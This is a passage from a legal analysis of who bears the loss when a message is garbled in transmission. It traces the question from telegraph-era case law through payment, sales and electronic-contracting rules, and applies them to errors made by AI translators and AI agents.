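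The receiver could even benefit from having no contract with the company. Gray distinguished several decisions against the clause on the ground that the plaintiff was the receiver, who had seen the conditions only on delivery and so could not have agreed to them in advance. The company might therefore owe a few dollars for a careless error if the sender sued, but the full loss if the receiver did.

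The receiver still had to show that the error had caused the loss. In a New York case that Lawson describes, a man wired a request for $500, the figure arrived as $5,000, and he ran off with the larger sum. The receiver, who had sent him the money, could not recover it from the telegraph company because the court attributed the loss to the theft rather than the error.

These rules largely determined who bore the loss in disputes between sender and receiver. Where the clause was valid, a sender bound by the garbled text bore the loss and got back only the fee. An English receiver could recover from neither the sender nor the company, so the gun seller in *Henkel v. Pape* bore the loss himself.

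### The limit becomes law

In 1910 Congress placed interstate and international telegraph services under the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railways. The law expressly allowed different rates for repeated and unrepeated messages. In 1916 Western Union filed its tariff, the official list of its rates and conditions, which included the limit on liability.

The following year, a cotton firm in Barcelona cabled its New Orleans branch to sell 200 bales. The number arrived as 2,000, and the firm lost $31,095. It had not used Western Union's form and did not know about the limit, so it had a strong case under the old contract rule, and two lower courts awarded the full loss. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Esteve Brothers & Company* (1921), cut the award to $4.65, Western Union's share of the fee.

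Justice Brandeis reasoned that the limit was now part of the lawful rate. Federal law prohibited the company from favouring one customer over another, and paying the cotton firm in full would have given it more than other customers got for the same money. The limit applied whether or not the firm had agreed to it, "because when the rate is used, dissent is without effect". A customer who thought the limit unreasonable had to complain to the Commission. The same reasoning put the receiver's advantage in doubt, since that advantage had rested on never having agreed to the clause. The firm in this case, however, was both sender and receiver.

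In 1928 the Supreme Court removed the exception for gross negligence as well. The only real relief had come from the regulator. In 1921 the Commission ordered companies to accept liability of at least $500 for an unrepeated message. It observed that Western Union's rule had barely changed in over fifty years, although better equipment had made errors much rarer.

State law still applied to messages within a state, but a telegram between two towns in the same state could fall under federal law if its route crossed the state line. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Komatz Construction, Inc. v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1971), a builder sent a telegram from one Minnesota town to another and told the agent that it had to arrive by 2 p.m. It travelled through Detroit, Toronto and Winnipeg and wasn't ready until 4 p.m. A Minnesota statute would have given the builder all its damages, but because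 of the route, federal law applied and limited them to $500.

### Was the menu fair?

Kentucky's highest court, in a decision that Gray quotes, defended the clause as one that "only fixes the price of that responsibility". This defense has considerable merit. Repeating every telegram would have made family greetings more expensive in order to protect wool dealers. Primrose knew what was at stake and could have had his message repeated for 58 cents. With $20,000 at risk, the repeat was worth buying if it prevented a loss of that size even once in about 35,000 messages.

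The menu was therefore a reasonable way to buy accuracy but a poor way to buy compensation. A premium of 2% is fair only if about one insured message in fifty goes wrong and causes the loss of the whole insured sum. Breese could find no more than fifty reported lawsuits over errors in thirty years, during which millions of telegrams were sent. Lawsuits understate the number of errors, especially when a clause makes suing pointless, but hardly by enough to justify that premium. By 1921 Western Union was charging only 0.1% for the extra value of a domestic telegram.

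Customers also had little chance to shop around. *Telegraph Torts* puts Western Union's share of the industry at 90% in 1866. Under the terms in Breese's case, only a superintendent could sell insurance, and small towns had no superintendent.

The clause also covered errors that no repeat would have caught. In *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Abbott Supply Co.* (1950), a clerk marked a telegram as sent when it was still in the office, and it arrived about two weeks late. The customer argued that the $500 limit should apply only to mistakes that a repeat would probably have prevented. A federal appeals court had read the clause that way in 1908, and Justice Holmes had hinted at something similar in *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Czizek* (1924). The trial judge accepted the argument, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that federal law allowed only one limit for each rate, and reduced the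 jury's award from $1,023.75 to $500.

The customer's reading was fairer. A sender who turns down a cheap check can fairly bear the risk of the errors it would have caught, but that refusal is no reason to make the sender also bear the risk that a clerk will leave the message in the office.

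## How do payment, sales and civil codes place the risk today?

Modern codes settle the question that divided the telegraph judges, but the answer depends on the kind of message. An American bank is bound by its payment order even if a clearing system garbles it. A German seller can cancel a garbled offer but must pay for the harm the offer caused. Under the main treaty on international sales, a buyer whose complaint about faulty goods arrives garbled keeps its rights, and the seller bears the consequences of misreading it.

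### A payment order ten times too large

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the American states have enacted, governs transfers of money through banks, mostly for businesses. A payment order is an instruction to a bank to pay someone. Section 4A-206 covers orders sent to the bank through a funds-transfer system or another third-party communication system. The New York State Senate's *Transmission of Payment Order Through Funds-Transfer or Other Communication System* (2014) treats the system as the sender's agent for transmitting the order. If the order the system sends to the bank differs from the one the sender gave it, the version sent to the bank counts as the sender's order. The rule also covers cancellations and amendments, and the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (2025) has the same wording.

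Section 4A-206 reaches the same result as Emery in the lath case, but it relies on agency, an argument the Tennessee and Idaho judges had rejected. Ailshie's point about the limits of an agent's authority does not apply, because the section fixes the terms of the order regardless of what the sender authorised. The section also has no exception for a receiving bank that should have noticed the mistake, whereas Emery protected only innocent receivers.

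The official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the code, includes an example. A company gives its bank a batch of electronic payment orders. The bank passes them to an automated clearing house, which sends each one to the right bank. One order is for $100,000 to an account at Bank X, but a human error or a faulty machine turns it into $1,000,000. The company's bank has now issued an order for $1,000,000 and is responsible for the clearing house's mistake. Under section 4A-303, it can charge the company only the $100,000 the company ordered. The bank has to try to recover the other $900,000 from the payee, who may have spent it or gone bankrupt.

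The outcome changes if a Federal Reserve Bank runs the clearing house, because section 4A-206 excludes the Federal Reserve's systems. Under the comment, the Reserve Bank is an intermediary bank that receives an order for $100,000 and then issues its own. The extra $900,000 is therefore the Reserve Bank's error, and the company's bank owes only $100,000. Section 4A-107, reprinted in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), also lets Federal Reserve regulations and circulars override Article 4A where they conflict, so the Reserve Banks' exposure depends partly on the Federal Reserve's own rules.

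Article 4A does not settle what a private clearing house owes the bank whose order it garbled. The comment leaves that to their contract, the system's rules or other law. The bank is therefore in roughly the same position as the sender of a telegram was, and its claim may depend on the detailed terms.

The rule suits payments because a receiving bank handles too many orders to ask what each customer meant, and a bank that overpays can often recover the money. The phrase "other third-party communication system" probably covers an online AI service that rewrites a firm's payment instructions and forwards them to its bank. The rule does not cover an offer to sell chairs, which a buyer reads and can query before accepting.

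### Cancelling and paying for the harm

The German Civil Code also starts by holding the sender to the garbled text, but section 120, in LawEuro's *Title 1. Capacity to contract*, lets the sender avoid a declaration that "the person or facilities used for its transmission" got wrong, on the same condition as a declaration made by mistake. Under section 119, as translated in the University of Texas School of Law's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, the condition is that the sender would not have made the declaration if he had known the facts and considered the matter sensibly. A seller that would have lost €1,000 on a wrong price should easily meet that condition.

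The sender must act without undue delay after discovering the error. Ayer, with his two-week wait, might have been too late.

Section 122 of the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* (1956) requires a sender who avoids a declaration under section 119 or 120 to compensate the receiver. The sender owes the receiver's reliance loss even if the sender took every reasonable care, but never more than the receiver's expectation loss. The sender owes nothing if the receiver knew of the mistake or should have known.

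In the chair sale, the Lisbon seller would pay the buyer €150 for the wasted transport and keep its chairs. But reliance losses can be much larger. Suppose the market price has risen to €25 a chair when the seller avoids the contract, and the buyer can prove that it would have bought the same chairs elsewhere at €21 if it had not believed the message. The buyer lost a saving of €4 a chair, so the seller owes €4,000 for the price rise alone.

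### Two sets of model rules

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, publishes model rules called the Principles, which parties to international contracts can adopt. Article 3.2.3 (UNIDROIT, 2016) treats an error in transmission as a mistake by the person who sent the message. This looks like the German rule, but the conditions for avoiding the contract are much stricter. The mistake must be serious enough that a reasonable person would have insisted on materially different terms or refused the deal. The receiver must also have shared the mistake, caused it, or unfairly kept quiet when it knew or should have known of it. Otherwise, the sender can avoid the contract only if the receiver has not yet reasonably acted in reliance on it. A grossly negligent sender cannot avoid the contract.

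The Leeds buyer had no reason to doubt a price of €20, so the result depends on when it booked the transport. The seller could probably have avoided the contract and paid nothing before the booking, but afterwards it must deliver at €20 and loses €1,000. Spending €150 does not seem to justify entitling the buyer to €1,000, since the seller could refund the €150 instead. The rule also rewards a buyer for committing money before the seller has had time to find the error.

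The UNIDROIT Principles handle a rising market better. Under article 3.2.10, the receiver can stop the sender from avoiding the contract by promptly agreeing to the terms the sender meant. If the price of chairs has risen to €25, the buyer can agree to pay €21, and the seller then can't use the €1 translation error to escape the sale. The buyer would also have to accept the reservation about stock, so it could insist only on the 600 chairs in the warehouse. The German code has no such article, though many German lawyers would reach a similar result from the general duty of good faith.

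Under the official comments in UNILEX's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)*, a sender may have to bear the risk if it uses a method that it knows or ought to know is unsafe. A seller that had already caught its AI translator changing prices would meet that condition. The comments also treat transmission as over once the message reaches the receiver, so article 3.2.3 does not apply if a correct message arrives and the receiver's own machine prints a mangled copy. The drafters were thinking of printers, but the reasoning also fits an email program that mistranslates a correct Portuguese offer on arrival. The buyer would then have to argue that it was the mistaken party and meet the same strict conditions.

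The seller probably couldn't rely on article 4.7 to make its Portuguese original prevail. The article gives preference to the original version when two language versions conflict, but only if both are equally authoritative. An English text that one side's software produced, and that neither side agreed to treat as authoritative, would hardly qualify. Traders can agree in advance that the original governs, but the party who can't read it then bears the whole risk of mistranslation. How a court would handle any of this is a guess, since UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* lists no decisions under article 3.2.3.

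European scholars drafted a rival set of rules, the *Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR)* (von Bar, Clive and Schulte-Nölke, 2009), which no legislature has enacted. One of its articles says that an inaccuracy in communication may count as a mistake (see the comparative table in Bonell and Peleggi, 2009, *UNIDROIT Principles and Draft Common Frame of Reference*). The DCFR's general rule on mistake is stricter for senders than UNIDROIT's. A sender cannot avoid the contract merely because the receiver has not yet relied on it. The sender must also have been unwilling to contract except on "fundamentally" different terms, and the receiver must have been in a position to know that. A price difference of 5% might well fail this test.

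Under the European rules, the seller would lose €1,000 even if it phoned a minute after the buyer accepted. National laws differ widely on mistakes that the other party should have noticed, and *The Draft Common Frame of Reference*, a 2008 article, calls the European rule on such mistakes a workable compromise.

### Notices that go wrong after the sale

The UN sales convention (CISG) shifts the risk to the addressee for many messages sent after the contract is made. Under article 27 (CISG-online, *Art. 27 CISG*), a party that sends a notice by appropriate means can still rely on it if it arrives late, with errors or not at all. The case digest from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, confirms that the addressee bears this risk only once there is a contract. Offers and acceptances have to reach the other party, so article 27 would not apply to the Lisbon offer.

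If the convention governs the sale, it could help the buyer later on. Suppose 40 of the chairs arrive cracked. The buyer must tell the seller within a reasonable time or lose its claim. It writes, "We cannot accept 40 of the chairs," but its translator drops the "not". The seller reads this as acceptance, but the buyer has still given valid notice. This is reasonable because the seller's breach made the notice necessary. CISG-online's *Secretariat Commentary Article 28 CISG* applies the same principle to a notice that ends the contract, where the consequences for an unsuspecting seller are much more serious.

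Much depends on whether an AI translator is an appropriate means. A tool that both firms had used for months probably is, but an untested one may not be for a notice ending a large contract. An opinion by the CISG Advisory Council (2024), a private group of scholars, divides the risks of electronic messages according to who controls the equipment. An addressee normally bears the risk of its spam filter and server, because it can choose better ones. A sender bears the risk of misspelling the address. If courts extended this reasoning to translation, each party would bear the risk of errors by the translator it had switched on.

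### Banks that disclaim translation errors

In a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents certain documents, such as proof of shipment. Most credits adopt the ICC's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), known as UCP 600. Article 35 frees banks from liability for errors in transmitting messages, provided they follow the credit's requirements. Where the credit gives no instructions, the exemption applies even if the bank chose the delivery service. This nearly reverses the choice-of-means rule, since the bank makes the choice and its customers bear the loss.

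The same article disclaims liability for "errors in translation or interpretation of technical terms". A bank will read this as covering every mistranslation, but a customer can argue that "technical terms" limits the whole phrase, and a price or a delivery date is not a technical term. Article 9 also helps the customer, because a bank that passes a credit on to the seller vouches that its advice "accurately reflects" the terms it received. If that bank ran the credit through an AI translator that changed the shipping date, the disclaimer would favor the bank and article 9 would favor the customer. The bank can avoid the problem by sending the credit untranslated, as article 35 allows, but the seller then has to find its own translator.

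Article 37 places the risk of using another bank on the buyer who applied for the credit. The rulebook protects sellers in one case. If a bank authorised to handle the credit finds the seller's documents in order and they are then lost on the way to the buyer's bank, the buyer's bank must still pay.

These provisions are unlikely to change soon. GTR's *Banking Commission to focus on education after vote against rulebook revision* reported in 2026 that the ICC's national committees had voted overwhelmingly against revising the rules. The ICC is instead working on guidance on interpreting them.

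### The chairs under three solutions

The codes and the telegraph cases offer three basic ways to divide the loss between the Lisbon seller and the Leeds buyer. The figures hold if the market price stays at €21 and nobody recovers anything from the provider.

| Solution | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The garbled price binds the sender | Loses €1,000 | Gets its €1,000 bargain |
| No contract | Loses nothing | Bears the €150 transport cost |
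| Avoidance with reliance damages | Pays €150 | Gets its €150 back |

If the seller has to deliver at €20 a chair, €1,000 moves from the seller to the buyer, but the chairs are still worth €21,000. Wasted transport, however, leaves the two traders poorer as a group. They can avoid that loss by agreeing on a new sale at €21 and using the lorry the buyer has already booked.

The rules also affect how much care each side takes. Suppose the translator gets the price wrong in one offer in 500. A seller bound by the garbled price could justify spending up to €2 per offer on a check that caught every such error. If the seller owed only reliance damages, the check would be worth 30 cents per offer, which is also the average waste it would prevent. With no contract, the seller would have no direct reason to check, although it might still worry about losing customers. The buyer would have a reason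 to confirm the price before booking transport, but it probably wouldn't bother, since its expected loss is only 30 cents.

On these figures, reliance damages give the seller about the right incentive, but the buyer's losses can be hard to prove. A buyer can produce an invoice for transport but may struggle to show which other offers it would have accepted, and a seller that expects such claims to fail will take too little care. This is the best argument for enforcing the garbled price, and it is strongest in fast-moving markets, where buyers pass up many other deals without leaving a record. Reliance damages also give the buyer little reason to check anything that looks normal, because the seller will reimburse the buyer.

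Here the seller is better placed to check, even if it reads no English. It knows it meant €21 and can look for that number in the translation before sending it. It would have much more trouble noticing that "subject to stock" had disappeared.

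## What do electronic-contracting laws say about machine error?

From the 1990s, legislators and international bodies wrote rules for contracts that computers make. They soon agreed that a computer can commit its user to a deal that no human has read. But they mostly left it to the older law of mistake to determine who bears the loss when the computer gets the terms wrong.

### A contract that nobody read

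The main American statute is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model text for state legislatures. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), 49 states have adopted it. Under the act, an "electronic agent" is a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing each act. An online bookshop's ordering system and a personal agent that emails a seller while its user sleeps are both electronic agents. A translation program probably isn't one if the seller looks over the result and presses "send", even if the seller can't read the translation, because a person has acted before the message goes out.

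Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. A user therefore can't escape a deal merely because no human meant to make it. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the comment, that includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. If a company's computer automatically orders stock when supplies run low, the order is the company's. The drafters thought of the machine as a tool and its user as generally responsible for what it does. In 1999, they foresaw that AI might produce programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to adapt the definition of electronic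 agent if that happened.

Attributing a record to someone does not by itself determine the record's effect, which Section 9 leaves to the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws went further in the preface, writing that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine". But the preface also states that the act does not change the substantive rules of contract, which include the rules on mistake.

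### One hundred widgets become a thousand

Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors that occur when one party transmits a record to the other. The official comment gives the example of a buyer who sends an order for 100 widgets, which the buyer's own computer system changes to 1,000. That is a change, whereas it is an error if the buyer means 100 but types 1,000 and sends the order before noticing. Only the change is a mistransmission as this report uses the term, because the mistyped order arrives exactly as the buyer sent it.

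The drafters did not say whether the buyer has to pay for 1,000 widgets. That depends first on whether the parties had agreed on a security procedure, a way of checking who sent a record or whether its contents have changed. Calling back to confirm counts, as do codes and encryption. If one party followed an agreed procedure for detecting errors and the other did not, the party that followed it may avoid the garbled record, provided the other would have detected the error by following it too. The rule applies whichever party sent the record, and whether a person or a machine caused the error.

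Suppose an American state's law governed the chair sale, and the two firms had agreed to attach a line of plain figures to every offer, which the buyer's software would compare with the translated text. The seller attaches the figures, but the buyer has turned the comparison off. The seller may then avoid the offer at €20, and the buyer bears the €150 it spent on transport. The figures would not have shown that "subject to stock" was missing, though, so if that were the only error, the seller would have to rely on the law of mistake.

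This rule works better than the telegraph companies' repeated-message rule did, because skipping a check counts against a party only if the check would have caught the error. The customer in the Delaware case about the forgotten telegram argued for the same limit and lost.

The remedy does little for a party that wants to keep the deal. If the seller had been the one to leave out the figures, the buyer would have had a right to avoid an offer it was pleased with, but section 10 would have given it no claim for its €150.

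*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes a verifiable chain of authority linking an AI agent to the person it acts for, which it argues would be the digital equivalent of an agreed security procedure. Such a record would help show under section 9 whose agent sent a message. But an agent with valid credentials can still write €20 instead of €21. The credentials would reveal this error only if they also included a limit, such as the lowest price the agent may offer.

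### A slip of the finger

Someone who mistypes an order on a website may have no one to contact before the goods ship. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act therefore lets an individual avoid the effect of their own error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must promptly notify the other party and take reasonable steps to return anything received, or to destroy it if instructed. An individual who has already benefited from the goods loses this right.

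Under that last condition, according to the official comment, a buyer can't undo a purchase of information it has already had access to, or of something that has changed in value before the buyer could first return it. A shop can keep the rule from applying by showing customers a confirmation screen, but not through its terms and conditions, because section 10 doesn't let the parties vary the rule by agreement.

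The official comment confines the rule to human error, although people sometimes read it as a general right to cancel whatever an AI agent gets wrong. The comment classes a mistake by the electronic agent as a "system error", which falls under the agreed security procedure if there is one and otherwise under the law of mistake. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* correctly describes the rule as relief for an individual who errs.

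A customer who types 11 books instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation step can use the rule. The rule doesn't apply if the customer asks for 1 book and the shop's chatbot records 11. It also doesn't apply if the customer's own Dot orders 11, because the Dot made the mistake and isn't somebody else's agent.

It seems backwards that the statute gives a right to a customer who typed the wrong number but not to one who typed the right number. In practice, a customer whose order was changed by the shop's chatbot should do well under ordinary contract law, since she can show that she ordered one book and the shop's own machine added the other ten. A customer whose own agent made the error is in a much weaker position, because to the shop the order for eleven looks like any other.

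### Back to the law of mistake

If the widget buyer and seller had no security procedure, section 10 applies other law to their dispute, including the law of mistake and their contract. The official comment cites the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Broadly, a party that was mistaken about something basic and did not bear the risk of the mistake can avoid the contract if the other party had reason to know of the mistake, if the other party's fault caused it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

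A seller that has filled a buyer's orders for 100 widgets every month for years has reason to know that an order for 1,000 is wrong. A seller that has never dealt with the buyer probably doesn't, and then the buyer has a weak case. The buyer can't use the argument that freed the Memphis meat dealer, because an independent telegraph company garbled the dealer's price, while the buyer's own system changed the order.

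Many AI relays fall between those two cases because the sender chooses the service but a provider runs it. UETA does not resolve the old disagreement on that point. Two states with the same section 10 can still reach opposite results if one state's courts follow Maine on garbled messages and the other's follow Tennessee.

The limit to errors in transmission matters mainly to a party that wants to rely on an agreed procedure. If the Lisbon seller pastes its offer into a translator and then emails the English version, the English arrives exactly as the seller sent it, so nothing changed in transmission. Under the official comment, the law of mistake also governs errors outside transmission.

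### The 1996 and 2005 texts

The UN's trade law commission has been more willing to decide who bears the loss. More than 90 states had enacted its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 13 deals mainly with disputes over who sent a message. A message counts as the sender's if an authorised person sent it, or if a computer programmed by the sender or its representative sent it automatically. The receiver may sometimes rely on a message that an unauthorised person sent, whereas Emery excluded forged telegrams from his rule.

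Article 13 also lets the receiver treat a garbled message as the one the sender meant to send, unless the receiver knew that transmission had introduced an error, or would have known by taking reasonable care or using an agreed procedure. This is the same result Emery reached, but unlike his reasoning, the rule does not depend on who chose the means of communication. The Leeds buyer could hold the Lisbon seller to €20 a chair, though hardly to €2. States can leave out articles when they enact a model law, so the figure of 90 may overstate how many have this rule.

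In 2005 the UN followed with a treaty, the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts. By 2024 it was in force in 18 states, and more than 30 had enacted its main provisions. In August 2026 Saudi Arabia's cabinet approved joining it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Convention Boosts Confidence in Saudi Arabia’s Cross-Border E-Commerce Transactions* (2026). The convention has no equivalent of article 13. Under its article 12, a party cannot challenge a contract solely because an automated system made it without human review. Section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act gives the same protection (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

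Article 14 of the convention covers input errors and closely resembles UETA's rule for individuals. Both require a human slip, such as pressing the wrong key, and apply only if the other side's system offered no chance to correct it. Article 14 is somewhat broader because it lets a company withdraw the part of a message that its employee got wrong. Neither rule helps the seller whose translator changed the price.

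### The person who uses the system

Both earlier texts assume that each party programs or operates its own system, or has somebody do so for it. When UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, it had in mind traders who use systems that other companies design and run, and who have little control over them. The Model Law expressly covers systems that can produce different outputs from the same input, as AI systems often do.

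"Attribution" has a narrower meaning in the new law than in the 1996 law. Article 13 of the 1996 law determines which of two people counts as the sender of a message. Article 7 of the new law connects a system's output with a person, so that nobody can answer a claim by blaming the machine. If the parties have agreed on an attribution procedure, that procedure takes priority. Otherwise, Article 7 attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

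The guide explains that a system's user should be the person with the strongest link to the action, and that a court should decide objectively who that is. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited from the action, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade. The user need not have known what the system was doing. A seller who sets a Muse agent to negotiate would ordinarily be its user, even though Meta runs the system.

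An unexpected result does not prevent attribution. The guide explains that attribution does not depend on anyone's state of mind, and that surprises should be handled under the rules on mistake. In practice, AI systems are also unpredictable by nature, so if users could disown every surprising act, they would keep the good bargains and reject the bad ones, and few people would risk dealing with an AI agent. Attribution is only a preliminary step, and Article 7 leaves other law to decide what the person owes.

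### When the other side should have noticed

UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces. Article 8 of its new model law relaxes this when the business could not reasonably have expected the system's action, and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the business did not expect it. The other party then can't rely on the action, so there may be no contract, or a particular term may not be part of it.

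The article covers programming errors, transmission errors, outside interference, and unexpected output from systems that work as designed. It does not cover a person's typing errors. Parties can agree to exclude the article, and states can enact the model law without it. Negotiators generally thought that existing law could deal with unexpected output, and some feared that a special rule would interfere with national law on mistake.

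If the translator had offered the chairs at €2, the buyer would have had every reason to see that the seller didn't mean it. At €20 the buyer had no such reason, so Article 8 doesn't help the seller. This test resembles Emery's exception for receivers who had cause to suspect a telegram. The German code would let the seller cancel even at €20, but the seller would have to pay reliance damages. Article 8 provides for no compensation, since a receiver that ignored an obvious error would not deserve any.

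It is harder to judge what a user could reasonably have expected. The guide supports asking this about the particular action at the time the system carried it out. Anyone who uses an AI translator knows that it sometimes changes numbers. If that general knowledge were enough to make an error expected, article 8 would protect hardly any user of AI, and every warning that a system can make mistakes would weaken its customers' position. The guide allows information about the system to count, but notes that it may not be decisive if the user could not readily understand it.

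The guide also records a view from the negotiations that would make article 8 less useful to senders. Under this view, an action is unexpected only if the party would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had it known of the action. A 5% error might not qualify, even if it was very surprising.

Suppose the buyer's Dot accepts the chairs at €2 before any human has read the offer. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule on what a party knows or intends when a machine acts for it, but left the matter to judges. Article 8 reduces the problem because, under the guide, the condition is met if a reasonable person in the buyer's position ought to have known. A buyer should not be able to keep an obviously mistaken bargain just because it has stopped reading the offers it receives.

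There is little sign yet of legislation based on the 2024 law. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expected such legislation to take time because legislators probably have more urgent priorities.

### European rules for digital assistants

The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced model rules for AI applications that consumers use to make contracts. The institute's members adopted the rules on 15 April 2025, but the institute is an independent non-profit organisation, so the rules have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them. They cover both the consumer's contract with the company that supplies the assistant and the contracts the assistant makes with traders.

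Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the drafters, explained the rules at an event summarised in the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). Article 6 preserves the consumer's control by having the supplier build the assistant so that the consumer confirms a contract or has a chance to object, or by letting consumers opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer if they depart from what the consumer could reasonably expect, for instance because the assistant malfunctions or exceeds its task.

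UNCITRAL's 2024 model law is structured differently. It still attributes an unexpected act to the user, who can escape its effects only if the other party should have noticed. Under Article 22, the act is instead not attributed to the user at all. If a consumer's assistant buys eleven books instead of one, the shop may have acted on an order attributed to no one. At the event, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether the rules were fair to traders when an assistant behaved unpredictably.

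There is a reasonable case for favouring consumers here, because a shop can spread the cost of a few cancelled orders across all its sales, while a consumer can neither inspect the assistant nor insure cheaply against its errors. The case is much weaker when the trader is a person selling a used keyboard. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* notes that the rules also deal with suppliers' liability to third parties. A trader might therefore be able to pass the loss on to the supplier. Tang thought some of the liability rules too burdensome for suppliers, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions might go too far and hold back innovation.

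The Commission has since begun its own reform of consumer law. It proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and the headline of Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) suggests that the Act would cover personal agents.

### Draft terms for businesses

The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on contract terms that businesses could adopt in their dealings with each other without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner wrote the working draft of 28 May 2026, which the institute's governing bodies had not approved. The project is due to run until March 2027, according to the institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

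The draft attributes a system's acts to the business that uses it and offers several ways of treating an "unexpected outcome". Whether they apply depends on how that term is defined, and the draft proposes three alternative definitions. Suppose two firms' framework contract allows their AI agents to quote prices within 10% of a list price of €21. The seller sets its agent a minimum of €21, but the agent quotes €20, which is within the contract's range but below the seller's minimum.

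| Definition of an unexpected outcome | Does the €20 quote count? |
|---|---|
| An action outside the limits in the contract | No, because €20 is within 10% of €21 |
| An action the parties could not reasonably expect from such a system | Arguable |
| An action that departs from the user's own settings | Yes, because the seller set a minimum of €21 |

The test based on the user's settings is the easiest to apply to a translation or negotiation error, but it is risky for the other side. The buyer can't see the seller's minimum, so it could lose its bargain because of a number only the seller knew. It would also have to trust the seller's account of that number.

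The drafters offer four versions of what happens next. The simplest releases the user from any unexpected outcome. Another also requires prompt notice, and a user who misses the deadline stays bound. A more cautious version lets the user object, but the action loses its effect only if both parties agree, which in practice gives the buyer a veto.

The most generous rule lets the user accept or reject an agent's unexpected action, which invites speculation. Suppose a seller's agent unexpectedly quotes €20 for a chair. If the market price falls to €18 that afternoon, the seller will accept the quote, but if it rises to €25, the seller will reject it. Requiring prompt notice gives the seller less time to speculate, although a few hours may be enough in a fast market.

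None of the four makes the user pay for money the other side has wasted. The draft has an optional indemnity for losses from a system that the contract does not permit, so a seller that used an unapproved translator might have to cover the buyer's €150. The parties could easily extend that indemnity to approved systems that make errors, which would give them something like the German rule.

### A translator that works for both sides

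All these laws work best when the system clearly belongs to one party, but they also work tolerably well for tools at the receiver's end. Under section 15 of UETA, a message generally arrives when it enters the system that the receiver uses for such messages, in a form that system can process, even if nobody has looked at it. If an inbox summary omits "subject to stock", the buyer has still received the full offer, including that reservation. If the buyer's email program mistranslates a Portuguese offer after it arrives, the buyer has still received the original and would have to argue mistake, as it would under the UNIDROIT Principles. An automatic receipt would not help the buyer, because under section 15 it proves that a message arrived but not that its contents matched what the seller sent.

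Attribution becomes difficult when the two traders negotiate through one translation service that both have switched on. For two businesses sharing a platform's automated system, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner suggest attributing to each party only the kinds of action that party would take, so that an offer belongs to the seller and an acceptance to the buyer. This makes sense for a system that places and fills orders, but it does not settle who is responsible for a translation, because translating a Portuguese offer into English for an English buyer is both the last step in making the offer and the first step in reading it.

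UNCITRAL's factors don't settle it either. Neither trader controls how the translator works, and both benefit from it. The remaining factors are who brought the translator into the conversation and any custom in the trade. If the seller proposed it, attributing the English text to the seller seems right, and if the buyer insisted on it, the buyer has little ground for complaint. If both joined a call on which translation was already running, there is a modest argument for attributing the text to the seller, who is better placed to check the price. But article 7 refers to "the person" who uses the system, and has no provision for two equally responsible users or for dividing the loss between them.

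A platform that translates messages by default is a harder case, because neither trader may have asked for a translation or known about it. The platform deployed the translator and controls its settings, so on UNCITRAL's factors it has a strong link to the English text. But the platform isn't selling the chairs, so if the words "€20" are attributed to it and not to the seller, the seller made no offer at that price. There is then no contract at €20, and the buyer is left with the €150 transport bill. The 2024 model law leaves any claim against the platform to other law.

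The platform can also settle attribution in advance. Article 7 gives effect to attribution procedures in platform rules that both parties have accepted, even for messages sent before they have a contract with each other. If the original text always prevailed under those rules, the risk would fall on the receiver, who can't read it. The rules could instead make users answer for their messages in whatever language they appear, which would put the risk on the sender, who may not know that a translation exists. The platform has little reason to care which trader loses, as long as it doesn't have to pay. Consumer law may override such rules when one of the users is a consumer, but two businesses would usually be bound by them.

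Without such rules, an American court would find no answer in the statute, even though the mistranslation would be the plainest example of a change in transmission that section 10 could cover. A platform's translator is the nearest modern equivalent of the telegraph company, since it stands between the parties, belongs to neither and works by its own methods. The Tennessee court's reasons for refusing to bind the sender are stronger here than in 1889, because the Memphis dealer at least decided to send a telegram, whereas the chair seller only wrote a message in Portuguese.

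## Is an AI relay a tool, a messenger, an interpreter or an agent?

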